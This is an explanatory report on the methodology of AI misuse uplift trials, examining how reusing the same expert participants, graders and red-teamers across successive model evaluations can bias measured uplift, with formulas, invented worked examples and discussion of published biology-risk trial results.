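# Reusing the Same Experts in Successive AI Misuse Trials

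## What an AI misuse uplift trial is and why experts are asked back

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers who study misuse pick tasks that stand in for part of a harmful project, such as planning laboratory work with a dangerous virus or attacking a practice computer network. They compare the performance of people who have the model with that of similar people who do not, and the difference is the *uplift*. AI companies use these trials to help decide what safeguards a new model needs.

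Some of these trials need participants with advanced training, who are hard to find, and new models arrive weeks apart. An organiser who has found a dozen suitable biologists therefore has good reason to ask them back for each new model. But people learn from taking part, some drop out, and those who keep returning may differ from those who stop. Changes in results from one model to the next can then be partly due to the participants.

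Organisations define "uplift" differently. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute associates the term with bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions, without measuring human performance. Only the human sense matters for the question of returning experts, which is the difference in performance between people with the model and comparable people without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 practitioners with experience of running such studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because this difference can be zero or negative.

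### One trial, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an expert trial on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and reported it in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The participants were PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence. Each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve worked with the model (the *AI arm*) and six had only the internet (the *control arm*). The 96-point scoring rubric included 18 "critical-failure gates", each a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail.

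Protocols from the AI arm contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and Anthropic reports that they were significantly better than those from the control arm. The difference between the two arms is the uplift. The company had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable, and the AI arm's average was well above that. No participant produced a complete protocol.

In another arm, ten biologists worked with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and averaged 6.6 critical failures. This arm allows a comparison between two models, which is valid only if the people in the two arms are alike in everything else, including what they have done before.

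Random assignment is the usual way to make arms alike. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms. If chance decides who gets the model, talented and careless people should be spread about equally across the arms. Random assignment works poorly with small groups, though, because one unusually good biologist in an arm of six can noticeably shift the average.

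The meaning of uplift also depends on what the control arm is allowed to use. Control participants commonly have ordinary internet access, but Paskov and colleagues heard of studies in which they could consult human experts or use other software. Control participants may also break the rules and open a chatbot, which is far easier than obtaining an experimental drug in a medical trial. A returning expert in the control arm may use what she learned from an earlier model without breaking any rule.

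### Novices, experts, graders and red-teamers

Many uplift trials do not use experts. *Novice trials* test whether a model lets people with little training do things they otherwise could not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the best-known laboratory example. Its organisers split novices evenly between an arm with large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and an arm with the internet. The novices had five laboratory tasks to work on in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the number of participants at 153 in a post on the lessons of the trial. There were signs that the language models helped at single steps, but they had no significant effect on whether novices completed the core tasks from end to end.

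*Expert trials* address a different risk. Anthropic distinguishes a model that helps people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, a threshold it labels CB-1, from one that helps expert-backed teams make new and far worse weapons, labelled CB-2. A trial with novices provides little evidence about the second risk, because those teams already know a great deal.

There is no sharp line between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines "non-experts" for biological tasks as people who have taken at least one relevant college course but have not finished a degree in the field. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Testing this middle group makes some sense. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic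 university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

The distinction affects who can be reused. After eight weeks in a laboratory, a novice is no longer quite a novice, so an organiser who wants novices has to find new ones, and the supply is large. A biologist with a doctorate still meets the entry criteria after taking part, so the organiser can't tell from those criteria that she has changed.

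Experts also serve as graders and red-teamers in misuse testing. *Graders* score what the participants produce. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the graders were subject-matter experts who did not know which group had written each plan, which protects the scores from their opinions of AI. *Red-teamers* probe the model themselves and judge how dangerous it is. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate the model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the sort a world-leading expert might offer). The median rating was 2.

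Such a rating is a judgement of uplift made without a control arm, so nobody observes what the same expert, or a comparable one, would have achieved without the model. Gupta and colleagues value red-teaming as a way to discover failures and to show that a dangerous capability exists, but argue that on its own it is not a stable basis for deciding whether a model systematically helps a whole population of users. Like participants, graders and red-teamers can come back for the next model. Their standards may shift as they get used to better models, whereas the difficulty with returning participants lies in their performance.

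### Why organisers ask the same experts back

The most obvious reason for asking experts back is that they are scarce. Organisers can't recruit real attackers for a study, so they look for stand-ins, who in an expert trial need rare skills. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described recruitment as a central constraint, particularly in biosecurity, cybersecurity and law. One of them pointed out that organisers can't simply rerun an uplift study on another model like a fixed set of test questions: "You'd have to recruit a new group of participants", which the interviewee thought was not necessarily realistic. The shortage is also much of the reason for running these trials. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, one argument for placing the model below CB-2 is that its weaknesses limit its ability to replace "scarce human expertise".

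Cost is another reason to ask experts back. According to METR, the novice laboratory trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people's full attention for more than a year. METR adds that most of the cost is fixed, since giving participants another model is straightforward once they are there. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, so keeping the same people presumably saves even more.

Returning experts can also start sooner because they have already completed the initial checks and paperwork. A new participant has to pass an identity check and sign a confidentiality agreement before an organiser gives them a hazardous task and an unreleased model. Organisers publish little about this process, so it is hard to say how much time inviting experts back saves.

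Safety is another reason to limit the number of people who take part. The biologists in Anthropic's virology trial used a version of Mythos Preview without the training that normally makes it refuse dangerous requests. Researchers are already careful about what they publish from these studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which reports a study of computer-based biology tasks, omits any operational detail that could help an attacker, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts had to authorise publication of the laboratory trial. Participants, however, have to see the uncensored task, so asking an expert back instead of recruiting a new one avoids adding another person who has seen it and used an unguarded model.

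Finally, METR notes that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, whereas a company typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Four new frontier models appeared while the novice trial was running, and the pace of releases has not slowed since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1. Anthropic published the card for Opus 5.5, with a new judgement on biological risk, three weeks later, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9.

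Automated tests could in principle keep up with this. But in an outside review of the biological and chemical risk judgement for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR observes that most of the judgement depends on testing that needs people, both experts and non-experts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the human trials on an earlier snapshot of the model because such trials take so long. Organisers this short of time will tend to invite the same experts again.

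### The standing panel and its four problems

A *standing panel* is a pool of vetted experts whom an organiser keeps on call and uses in more than one trial. Each trial in the series is a *round* and usually covers one new model. A round can include both *returning participants*, who have taken part before, and *fresh participants*, who have not. It makes little difference whether the organiser keeps a formal register or just invites the same people again. For instance, some of the red-teamers who rated Mythos Preview had also tested Opus 4.6.

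A standing panel can go wrong in four ways. Suppose a virologist takes part in a spring round and is invited back in the autumn.

- A *practice effect* is a change in performance that comes from having done the same or a similar task before. In the autumn she writes a better protocol, with or without a model, because she remembers how much detail such a protocol needs.
- *Carryover* is a lasting effect of an earlier condition. The spring model taught her how to get past a step she had never understood, and in the autumn she uses that knowledge in the control arm, where her work is supposed to show what people can do without AI.
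- *Attrition* is the loss of participants between rounds or during one. Three of her colleagues found the spring model useless and decline to come back, so the panel loses the very people whom AI helped least.
- *Selection toward cooperative participants* begins with the organiser as much as with the experts. Short of time, he first invites those who met their deadlines and followed instructions, and ends up with a panel of unusually diligent people who may also be unusually willing to work with a chatbot.

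Practice and carryover change the participants themselves, while attrition and selection change who takes part. Any of the four can raise or lower the measured uplift. For example, a participant who has become good at questioning a chatbot benefits only in the arm that has one, which widens the gap between the arms. A participant who has become better at virology does well in either arm, which may leave less for the model to add. Kelly and colleagues list selection and attrition among the familiar threats to any randomised trial, but with a standing panel they can also build up from round to round.

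Returning experts' practice may make a trial more realistic in one respect, because a real attacker may practise too, and over months rather than 16 hours. METR suspects that trials may understate what a model can do in the world because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. In the novice trial, 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have used pictures to help with failed experiments. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who works at an AI company, said similarly that people new to generative AI might show little uplift at first and a good deal after six months of learning.

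The right participants depend on what a company wants to measure. Experienced returners will give a misleading estimate of how much a model helps people at their present level of skill, but they may give a better estimate than newcomers of how much it could help someone who has had time to master it. They are still an imperfect match for an attacker, because they may learn how graders score a protocol as well as getting better at the real task, and an attacker only needs the latter. An attacker without AI could also practise, so the control arm would need experienced people too.

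Misuse trials that compared returning and new participants in the same round would show how much this matters. There is little direct evidence of that kind, partly because of secrecy. The teams behind three of the 16 studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews did not expect to publish, for proprietary or security reasons, and one interviewee complained that it is often unclear from system cards whether participants had a day or a week.

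Most of the evidence therefore comes from other fields. Psychologists have given people the same test twice, and experimenters in several disciplines have moved people from one condition to another. A repeated trial with software developers is closer, since it involved AI and returning participants, but it did not involve misuse. Survey organisations and forecasting projects have the longest experience with asking the same people back. This evidence applies to misuse trials only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some problems than for others. People who tire of a survey may well drop out for similar reasons to people who tire of a virology exercise. But repeating a virology exercise could teach someone how to write a laboratory protocol, which answering a questionnaire repeatedly would not.

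## How earlier participation enters an uplift estimate

A virologist who returns for a second trial may write a better protocol because she has done the exercise before. If returning experts in both arms improve by the same amount, the difference between the arms stays the same. If one arm improves more than the other, part of the difference comes from practice, and the organiser will mistake it for an effect of the model.

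### Uplift as a formula

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment in terms of *potential outcomes*. In an uplift trial, each participant has two possible scores, one with the model and one without it, and the effect on her is the difference. Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, points out that nobody can observe both. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't spend the same year on the old one, so her score on the old course is unknown. Experimenters therefore estimate an average effect instead, from the difference between groups.

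Reusing experts complicates an uplift estimate because an expert's score in one round may depend on what she did in earlier rounds. In *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, which covers experiments that observe the same people repeatedly, John List (2025) lets each potential outcome depend on the current treatment, the treatments in every other period, and time itself. A simpler version that uses only a participant's *tenure*, the number of earlier rounds she has completed, is enough to show the main problem.

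For experts with tenure k in round t, the average scores are:

control score = b + g₀(k)

AI score = b + u(t) + g₁(k)

Here b is the score of a fresh participant without the model, and u(t) is the true uplift that the model in round t gives to fresh participants. Earlier participation adds g₀(k) to the score in the control arm and g₁(k) in the AI arm. Both are zero for someone who has never taken part. Subtracting the control score from the AI score gives:

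measured uplift = u(t) + g₁(k) − g₀(k)

If g₀ and g₁ are equal, they cancel. When practice adds 10 points with or without AI, a trial of only returning experts will find the same uplift as a trial of newcomers. List similarly states that an experimenter can adjust for anything that changes over time if it is the same for everyone and doesn't alter the effect of the treatment.

For the practice effect to cancel, the two arms must also have the same proportion of returning participants, which random assignment may not produce in a small trial. Suppose again that practice is worth 10 points in either arm, but that three-quarters of the AI arm and only a quarter of the control arm have taken part before. The AI arm then gains 5 points over the control arm from practice alone. An organiser can prevent this by randomising returning and fresh participants separately. For trials with fewer than 500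 people, Kelly and colleagues already recommend randomising within groups of similar AI literacy and expertise, and prior participation would be a sensible addition to those criteria.

### Why practice may help one arm more than the other

Earlier participation can lower measured uplift because the scoring scale has a maximum. Suppose fresh participants score 40 without the model and 65 with it, and practice would add 10 points to everyone's score, but the maximum is 70. The control arm then scores 50 and the AI arm 70, so measured uplift falls from 25 to 20. Kelly and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which experts already do the task almost perfectly and AI can't improve their scores. A standing panel may approach that point after several rounds even if the models are no better than before.

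A very hard pass mark can have the opposite effect, so that practice raises the measured uplift. No participant in Anthropic's virology trial produced a complete protocol. If graders had counted only complete protocols, practice might have enabled some people in the AI arm to pass while control participants who had improved just as much still failed.

Carryover from an earlier model mainly affects the control arm. In the AI arm, what an expert remembers from the spring model helps less, because she can ask the new model instead. So g₀ grows more than g₁, and the measured uplift falls. The size of the fall depends on what each expert did in earlier rounds, which tenure alone doesn't capture. An expert who was in the control arm in the spring has practised the task but learned nothing from the spring model, and g₀ averages over these experts and those who used the model.

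Experiments that move people from one condition to another usually assume that earlier exposure does not affect the later result, an assumption Holland calls *causal transience*. List considers this typically the most challenging assumption such experiments need. He illustrates it with an experiment by Gneezy, in which people judged a car salesman who had lied about a car's condition. Of those who read only about a lie that cost the buyer 250 dollars, 36 per cent called it very unfair. Only 18 per cent called the 250-dollar lie very unfair when they also read about one that cost 1,000 dollars. The figures show how much a second condition can change people's responses to the first, but they come from judgements of fairness and do not indicate the size of carryover in a laboratory exercise.

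Researchers often try to deal with the order of conditions by *counterbalancing*, in which half the participants work with the model first and then without it, and the other half do the reverse. In *Within-Subjects Designs*, Anthony Greenwald (1976) warns that this may fail if a treatment works better at some levels of practice than at others, because researchers can't separate the effect of the treatment from its interaction with practice. He adds that interference may run in only one direction. That seems likely with AI, since an expert can carry an explanation from the AI arm into the control arm but has nothing comparable to carry the other way.

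Leaving more time between rounds helps only if the effects of earlier participation wear off. Greenwald thinks a gap would probably work when testing how drugs affect reaction time, provided practice has no effect. But a biologist who has understood a laboratory step may remember it for years.

Skill at using AI raises the measured uplift because it helps only in the AI arm. An organiser worried about carryover could keep each expert in the same arm for every trial, so that control participants never see a test model. But the AI arm would then accumulate all the practice with AI. Greenwald suggests this kind of arrangement for researchers studying how a treatment works at different levels of practice. It is much less suitable for an organiser who wants to know only whether the new model is better than the last.

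People also get better at using AI outside trials, as one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out. This applies to new participants as much as to returning ones, so the improvement is part of u(t) in the formula. A rise in uplift between rounds can therefore reflect better users as well as a better model, even if every participant is new.

The effect of motivation is harder to predict. Kelly and colleagues describe control participants who become discouraged because they know that others have AI, as well as some who work harder to prove that they can do without it. An expert who liked having the model in the spring and has none in the autumn could react either way, so nobody can know in advance whether her reaction will raise or lower g₀.

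### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A new participant in the control arm scores 40 points. The true uplift is 15 points with the model in round 1 and 25 points with the better model in round 2. All the experts are new in round 1, and all return for round 2. Practice then raises their scores by 10 points in either arm, and those in the control arm gain another 5 points on average from what they remember of the first model's answers.

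| | Control arm | AI arm | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, fresh experts | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Round 2, the same experts | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Round 2 if the experts had been fresh | 40 | 65 | 25 |

The returning panel leads to three different errors:

- An error in *level* is an error in the score of one arm. The AI arm scores 75 in round 2, when fresh experts would have scored 65.
- An error in *uplift* is an error in the difference between the arms. The trial finds 20 instead of 25.
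- An error in *trend* is an error in the change between rounds. Uplift seems to have risen by 5, from 15 to 20, when it has really risen by 10.

An organiser might ignore the control arms and compare only the people who had a model. Their scores rose from 55 in round 1 to 75 in round 2, but half of that 20-point rise came from practice. Reusing the same panel therefore makes progress between the models look twice as large as it is by this method, and half as large by the method that uses the control arms.

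Comparing only the AI arms is a before-and-after comparison, so it also requires that nothing else has changed between the rounds, an assumption called *temporal stability*. List thinks this is more likely to hold when only minutes separate the measurements. Months may pass between rounds of a misuse trial, and in that time search engines may improve and experts may read new papers. If such changes help both arms equally, they cancel out in the uplift estimate, but they remain in full in a comparison of one AI arm with another.

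Which error matters depends on how a company uses the result. An error in level matters when the company sets a fixed limit for the AI arm's score, as Anthropic did for critical failures. Suppose a company in the invented example had decided to add safeguards once the AI arm scored 70. Fresh experts would have scored 65, below the threshold, and returning experts would have scored 75, above it. A company that acted only when uplift reached 25 would have made the opposite mistake and done nothing, because the returning panel showed an uplift of only 20.

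An uplift estimate can also be correct because errors in the two arms cancel. If returning experts in the AI arm had become better at using chatbots, and this had added 5 points to their scores, they would have scored 80 in round 2. The difference from the control arm would have been 25, which is the true uplift, but both arms would still have scored 15 points too high. The AI arm's score would have risen by 25 points between rounds instead of 10.

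The trend across rounds is wrong when the error in uplift changes from one round to the next. Suppose the experts return for round 3, and practice and memory help them exactly as much as in round 2. The uplift estimate will again be 5 points too low, but the change from round 2 to round 3 will be correct. If most of the learning happens the first time, the most misleading comparison is between a round in which every expert is new and the first round to which they return. Later comparisons are less misleading.

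A change in the share of returning participants can produce a trend in measured uplift even when the model and task stay the same. For example, a model with a true uplift of 25 might be tested in three trials. In the first, all participants are new, in the second, half have taken part once before, and in the third, all have. With the same practice and memory effects as above, the measured uplift falls from 25 to 22.5 to 20.

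### When some of the experts leave

Suppose now that practice has no effect and that a panel has twelve experts. Six would gain 30 points from having the model and the other six would gain 10, so the average uplift is 20. Three of the experts who would gain 30 points then leave, perhaps because people who are good with AI have many other offers. The average uplift for the remaining nine is (3 × 30 + 6 × 10) ÷ 9, or about 16.7.

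Randomly assigning the nine experts to the two arms makes the arms comparable, but it doesn't recover the missing 3.3 points. Over many repetitions, trials with these nine would average 16.7 points, which is the correct effect for them. In List's account of the theory, random assignment recovers the average effect among participants. Holland likewise defines an average effect over a particular population, and the population here is no longer the one the organiser started with.

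Departures also distort the measured trend between rounds. If the next model gives every expert 5 points more, average uplift among the original twelve would rise from 20 to 25 points. With only the remaining nine in the second round, the organiser would measure a rise from 20 to 21.7, about a third of the real improvement. Departures can just as easily exaggerate progress. If three of the experts who gain only 10 points had left instead, because they found the model useless, the average would have risen to 23.3 even with the same model.

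Counting each of the three remaining high gainers twice would restore the average of 20, but nobody knows who the high gainers are, because finding out would require both of a person's potential outcomes. An organiser might try to observe both by having each expert work with the model in one round and without it in another. List considers information about individual effects one of the main attractions of such designs, but it is reliable only if earlier exposure has no lasting effect. An expert who learned a great deal from the model in the first round would do well without it in the second, and would look like someone who had never needed it. Organisers can instead weight experts by characteristics they can record, such as training and experience with AI, which helps to the extent that these characteristics predict uplift.

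Participants who drop out during a round can also make the two arms differ after randomisation. Kelly and colleagues give the example of control participants who find the tasks hardest and leave, which makes the remaining control group more skilled. This should make uplift look smaller, since a stronger control group narrows the gap, although they write that it exaggerates the effect of AI. Uplift would look too large if the struggling participants left the AI arm instead.

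### Which users should the trial represent?

So far, u(t), the uplift for first-time participants, has served as the true value, but a company may have good reasons to choose a different target. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often ask how well users can do a task with AI now, when for safety purposes they want to know how well users would do with the model after a few years of getting better at using AI.

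A company asking about present uplift may be interested in first-time users or practised ones. Greenwald told psychologists to make the same choice before designing an experiment. To measure a treatment's effect on people with minimal practice, researchers have to use each person for one treatment only, so an uplift trial about first-time users needs new participants. To measure the effect on highly practised people, researchers should let participants practise until they stop improving before beginning the comparison. Future users can't be recruited, so an organiser can at best measure uplift at several levels of practice and extrapolate. Even then, the tools available to people without the model will have changed.

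Evaluators have good reason to treat practice as a bias. A company testing a new model wants to know whether it is more dangerous than earlier ones, which is hard to tell if the panel also learns from round to round. The amount of practice is also accidental. An expert who has taken part three times has had three short sessions, months apart, with models that are now out of date, which doesn't closely resemble anyone's experience outside the trial.

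One argument on the opposing side is that attackers can practise for as long as they like once a developer has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it), because nobody can take the model back. A trial with first-time users then measures the uplift of people who have barely started. Greenwald also rejects the idea that experiments in which each person receives only one treatment are automatically the standard for judging all others. A person's first attempts can be unusual, and researchers often discard them as a warm-up. In his view, whether a result applies outside the laboratory depends on how closely the experiment resembles the situation the researcher wants to understand. In AI trials, participants may also do well in the first session because they are excited about a new tool, an effect that Kelly and colleagues expect to fade.

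The control arm raises a similar dispute. In the worked example, control participants gained 5 points from what they remembered of the first model. This is contamination if the company wants to compare the new model with no AI at all. But the first model may have been on public sale for months by then, and biologists outside the trial may have learned the same things from it. If the company wants to know what the new release adds to what is already available, a control arm with this knowledge may be more realistic than one without it. Holland argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so an uplift of 20 or 25 points means little unless the organiser explains what the control participants already knew.

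However, if control participants always know what the previous model could have told them, every trial may find a modest uplift while the total effect of AI since the first round becomes very large. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A company that decides on safeguards one release at a time could miss a large danger that has built up in small steps.

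For many misuse decisions, practised users are probably the right target, because the attackers who matter most are unlikely to give up after two days. An organiser can represent them without a standing panel by deciding how much practice participants should have, giving everyone the same amount before randomisation, and using exercises that differ from the one that graders will score. Introductory training in AI was among the remedies that practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues. If the organiser repeats the same training in every round and keeps it independent of the model under test, the results are also easier to compare than those from returning experts, who bring a different amount of practice each time.

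### Why the size of the effect has to come from experiments

Nobody can work out g₀ and g₁ from theory. The causes described above push in different directions, so even the sign of the error in uplift is uncertain. In the worked example, the true rise in uplift was 10 points. The measured rise would have been zero if practice had added 10 points more in the control arm than in the AI arm, and 20 points if it had added 10 points more in the AI arm.

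The results of a trial with only returning experts don't separate the new model's effect from the effect of practice either. In the example, the organiser sees control and AI averages of 40 and 55 in round 1, then 55 and 75 in round 2. If nothing else has affected the control arm, its 15-point increase is g₀. The AI arm in round 2 is 35 points above the score of a fresh control participant, which is the sum of u(2) and g₁. The new model could account for 25 of those points and practice for 10, as the example assumed, but the same four averages would result if the model added 35 and practice nothing, or if the model added 15, no more than the old one, and practice 20.

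Fresh participants in round 2 would provide the missing information, because they would score about 40 without the model and 65 with it. But the trial would need many of them, because testing whether uplift differs between returning and fresh experts means testing an *interaction*, a difference between two differences. Kelly and colleagues estimate that this takes about four times as many participants as testing for the uplift itself. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with the internet involved eighteen biologists. Organisers of trials this small will have to take their estimates of g₀ and g₁ largely from bigger experiments on other tasks.

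## What published AI trials and their organisers reveal about returning experts

Anthropic has given a virology exercise to biologists working with three successive models, and some experts who rated one of its models have returned to rate the next. Its system cards show which results practice or carryover effects would distort, and how much weight the company gives to experts who have seen its earlier models. They do not compare returning and new participants in the same round, so readers cannot estimate the size of these effects from the cards.

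### The virology exercise across three models

In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that biologists using the model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using previous models, although their protocols still would not have worked. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compares an Opus 4.5 trial with results for two newer models. Graders counted critical failures out of 18, so a lower number means a better protocol.

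| Model | Biologists with the model | Average critical failures | Internet-only control arm | Days allowed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 11 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 6 (shared) | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 6 (shared) | 3 |

The average number of failures did not fall steadily from one model to the next. Biologists with Opus 4.6 averaged one more failure than biologists with Opus 4.5, although Anthropic describes the newer model as an upgrade in almost all cases. The average then fell by 2.3 with Mythos Preview.

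Anthropic warns that different conditions may explain some of these differences. Everyone had 16 hours to work, but the Opus 4.5 groups could spread them over four days and the later groups over three. Chance may explain some of the rest. In a group of ten, one person making ten extra failures raises the average by one.

Returning participants could also have affected the figures. Practice should reduce failures, so it is unlikely to explain the rise from 5.6 to 6.6. It could explain part of the fall from 6.6 to 4.3 if some of the biologists with Mythos Preview had done the exercise before. For example, if six of the twelve had returned and each had two fewer failures because of practice, the group's average would have fallen by one. The better model would then account for the remaining 1.3 of the 2.3 drop.

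Anthropic does not say whether anyone returned or how it assigned people to the arms. The groups in the table had 49 places in total, but the company does not report how many different people filled them.

It is also unclear when the ten biologists worked with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February card for that model already has a section on a virology protocol trial. In April the company presented the Opus 4.6 group alongside the Mythos Preview group, without saying whether its participants were new or the same as in February. A new group would have been a *bridge arm*, a group that uses the previous model under the current round's conditions. If the results came from February, the gap of 2.3 failures also includes the effects of anything else that changed over the next two months.

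Practice would also bring the group with the model closer to Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 failures. In April the group averaged 4.3, so practice would have had to remove 2.5 failures per person to reach the threshold, which is more than the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But this margin shrinks as models improve. If first-time biologists averaged 2.5 failures with some future model, returning biologists would cross the threshold by avoiding one more failure each.

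A biologist probably learns more from a first attempt if she sees her marked protocol afterwards, because it shows her which critical failures to avoid next time. Without that feedback, she may repeat most of them. Anthropic does not report whether participants get their results, so even the likely size of the practice effect is hard to guess.

Practice does not affect one part of the trial. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an *agent*, working through the task by itself with a wider set of tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' protocols, and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the human group. A model that starts each run afresh retains nothing from the previous round, so an organiser could give the old and new models the same task and tools and see how much the model itself had improved.

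Such agent runs would be a useful check, although they do not measure uplift, since a model can write well by itself and still be a poor assistant. If biologists with the new model did much better than last time but the agent runs hardly improved, the organiser would have reason to ask whether the biologists had changed.

### When an expert rates two models

Anthropic does report that people came back for one part of the testing, expert red-teaming. Experts who had tested both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview noticed improvements in tool use and chemistry. Two of them also raised their *feasibility* scores on the same scenario. Feasibility runs from 0, for a plan with fundamental errors in several steps, to 3, for one that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

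Using the same raters again removes one source of error, the difference in how strict people are. According to Anthropic, two of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the uplift scale, and the third gave it a 0. The average was 2, but without the third chemist the same model would have averaged 3. A company that uses a new panel for each model can easily mistake such a difference for progress or decline, whereas a chemist who was strict last time is likely to be strict again.

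This advantage depends on both the rater's standards and the rest of the exercise staying the same. The two experts who raised their feasibility scores may have done so because Mythos Preview was better. They may also have brought a better scenario, having found its weak points with Opus 4.6, or learned to ask better questions. Feasibility is a score for the plan, so it rises in all these cases. The uplift score is meant to isolate the model's contribution, but Anthropic does not report how these two experts' uplift scores changed.

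Anthropic also adjusts the exercise based on earlier rounds. The experts scored Mythos Preview on eight capabilities that had held models back in those rounds. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but a returning rater may be using a somewhat different form to judge the new model, and has more reason than a newcomer to look for the old weaknesses.

Comparisons by returning experts can affect important decisions. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, the level at which it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Red-teamers described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had evaluated, which was some of the strongest evidence against Anthropic's conclusion. Reviewers also found the model's citations more accurate than those of models they had tested before.

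"The strongest model I have evaluated" means more from an expert who has tested five models than from one who has tested two, but Anthropic does not give the experts' testing histories. A separate panel, run by the consultancy Deloitte, found Mythos 5 better overall than Mythos Preview. It is also unclear from the card whether the panel's members had tested both models themselves.

The next comparison had the opposite result. Anthropic reports that biologists who had evaluated both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5, although the company itself saw modest gains in capability. The experts may have become harder to impress. A score of 2 on the uplift scale means that the model "saves expert meaningful time", and the time saved depends on how the expert would otherwise work. An expert who has used AI at work all summer may see less time to save in September than she did in June.

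The experts may also have been right, and some automated test results are consistent with their judgement. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, which gives the same average. On a virology test with images, the two models were almost level, at 0.59 and 0.58. This is only weak support, because the same tests also showed no improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, where the experts did report one.

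Experience with earlier models can also change how red-teamers work. According to Anthropic's summary of the feedback on Mythos 5.1, the model begins with optimistic plans and readily revises them when challenged, and users who know how to challenge it catch more of its errors. Red-teamers had also complained of overconfidence and over-engineered plans in April and June. A returning expert knows these habits and will probably object sooner, which improves her plan and should raise its feasibility score. But she has also seen more mistakes and done more of the correcting herself, so she may give the model less credit. Returning experts could therefore raise feasibility scores and lower uplift scores even if the model has not changed.

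That is consistent with the higher feasibility scores in April and the flat or lower uplift scores in September, but real differences between the models would explain the scores equally well.

Drift in experts' standards matters most near a threshold. Anthropic treats expert ratings as a meaningful sign of possible CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give the top uplift score of 4. On a panel of twelve, that means four experts. No expert had given any model a 4 by September. If returning experts expect a little more of each new model, only two of them may give a 4 to a model that would have received it from four new experts, which would delay the warning.

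Anthropic could fairly easily check whether returning experts rate the same model differently from newcomers. For Mythos 5.1, it published a chart with a separate dot for each expert's rating, and it could show the returning experts in a different colour. With so few dots the answer would be rough, but several rounds together might be informative.

Graders may carry standards from round to round too. In another trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and the graders thought the results were consistent with those from earlier models. To judge that, a grader must either remember earlier plans or reread them, and Anthropic does not explain which the graders did. Memory is unreliable over several months. It would be safer to mix a few old plans in with the new ones and not tell the graders which are which.

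### Repeating a task and changing the teams

Anthropic ran an exercise in June and repeated it with a new model by September. In June, it paired six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, with people skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Anthropic took this as the strongest sign of CB-2 capability in any single evaluation, because the model seemed to make up for missing expertise.

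In September, Anthropic gave the same task to two specialist and three generalist teams using Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones.

The company does not say whether anyone took part in both exercises, which would matter a great deal for interpreting the results. A general microbiologist who returned in September would already have spent 16 hours on plant disease with a capable model and picked up some of the specialist knowledge she was supposed to lack. A returning specialist would have gained less, having known most of it beforehand. Returning participants would therefore narrow the gap between the teams and make the new model seem better at replacing expertise. The results show no obvious sign of this, since the specialists did better in September than in June, but eleven teams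 over two rounds are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The language-model experts deserve as much attention as the biologists. Anthropic believes that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often repeated attempts. A language-model expert who has already guided one team through the task has had one such attempt. People with this skill are probably also easier to find again than plant pathologists. An organiser who recruits new biologists but keeps the same language-model experts would still have a panel with some experience of the task.

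Neither exercise included teams without AI, so Anthropic relied on judgements of what such teams would have achieved. In June the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. In September seven of nine participants told the company that they could not have completed the task without the model. A new participant has to imagine how she would have managed without it, and this is harder for a returning participant because much of what she now knows about the task may have come from an earlier model.

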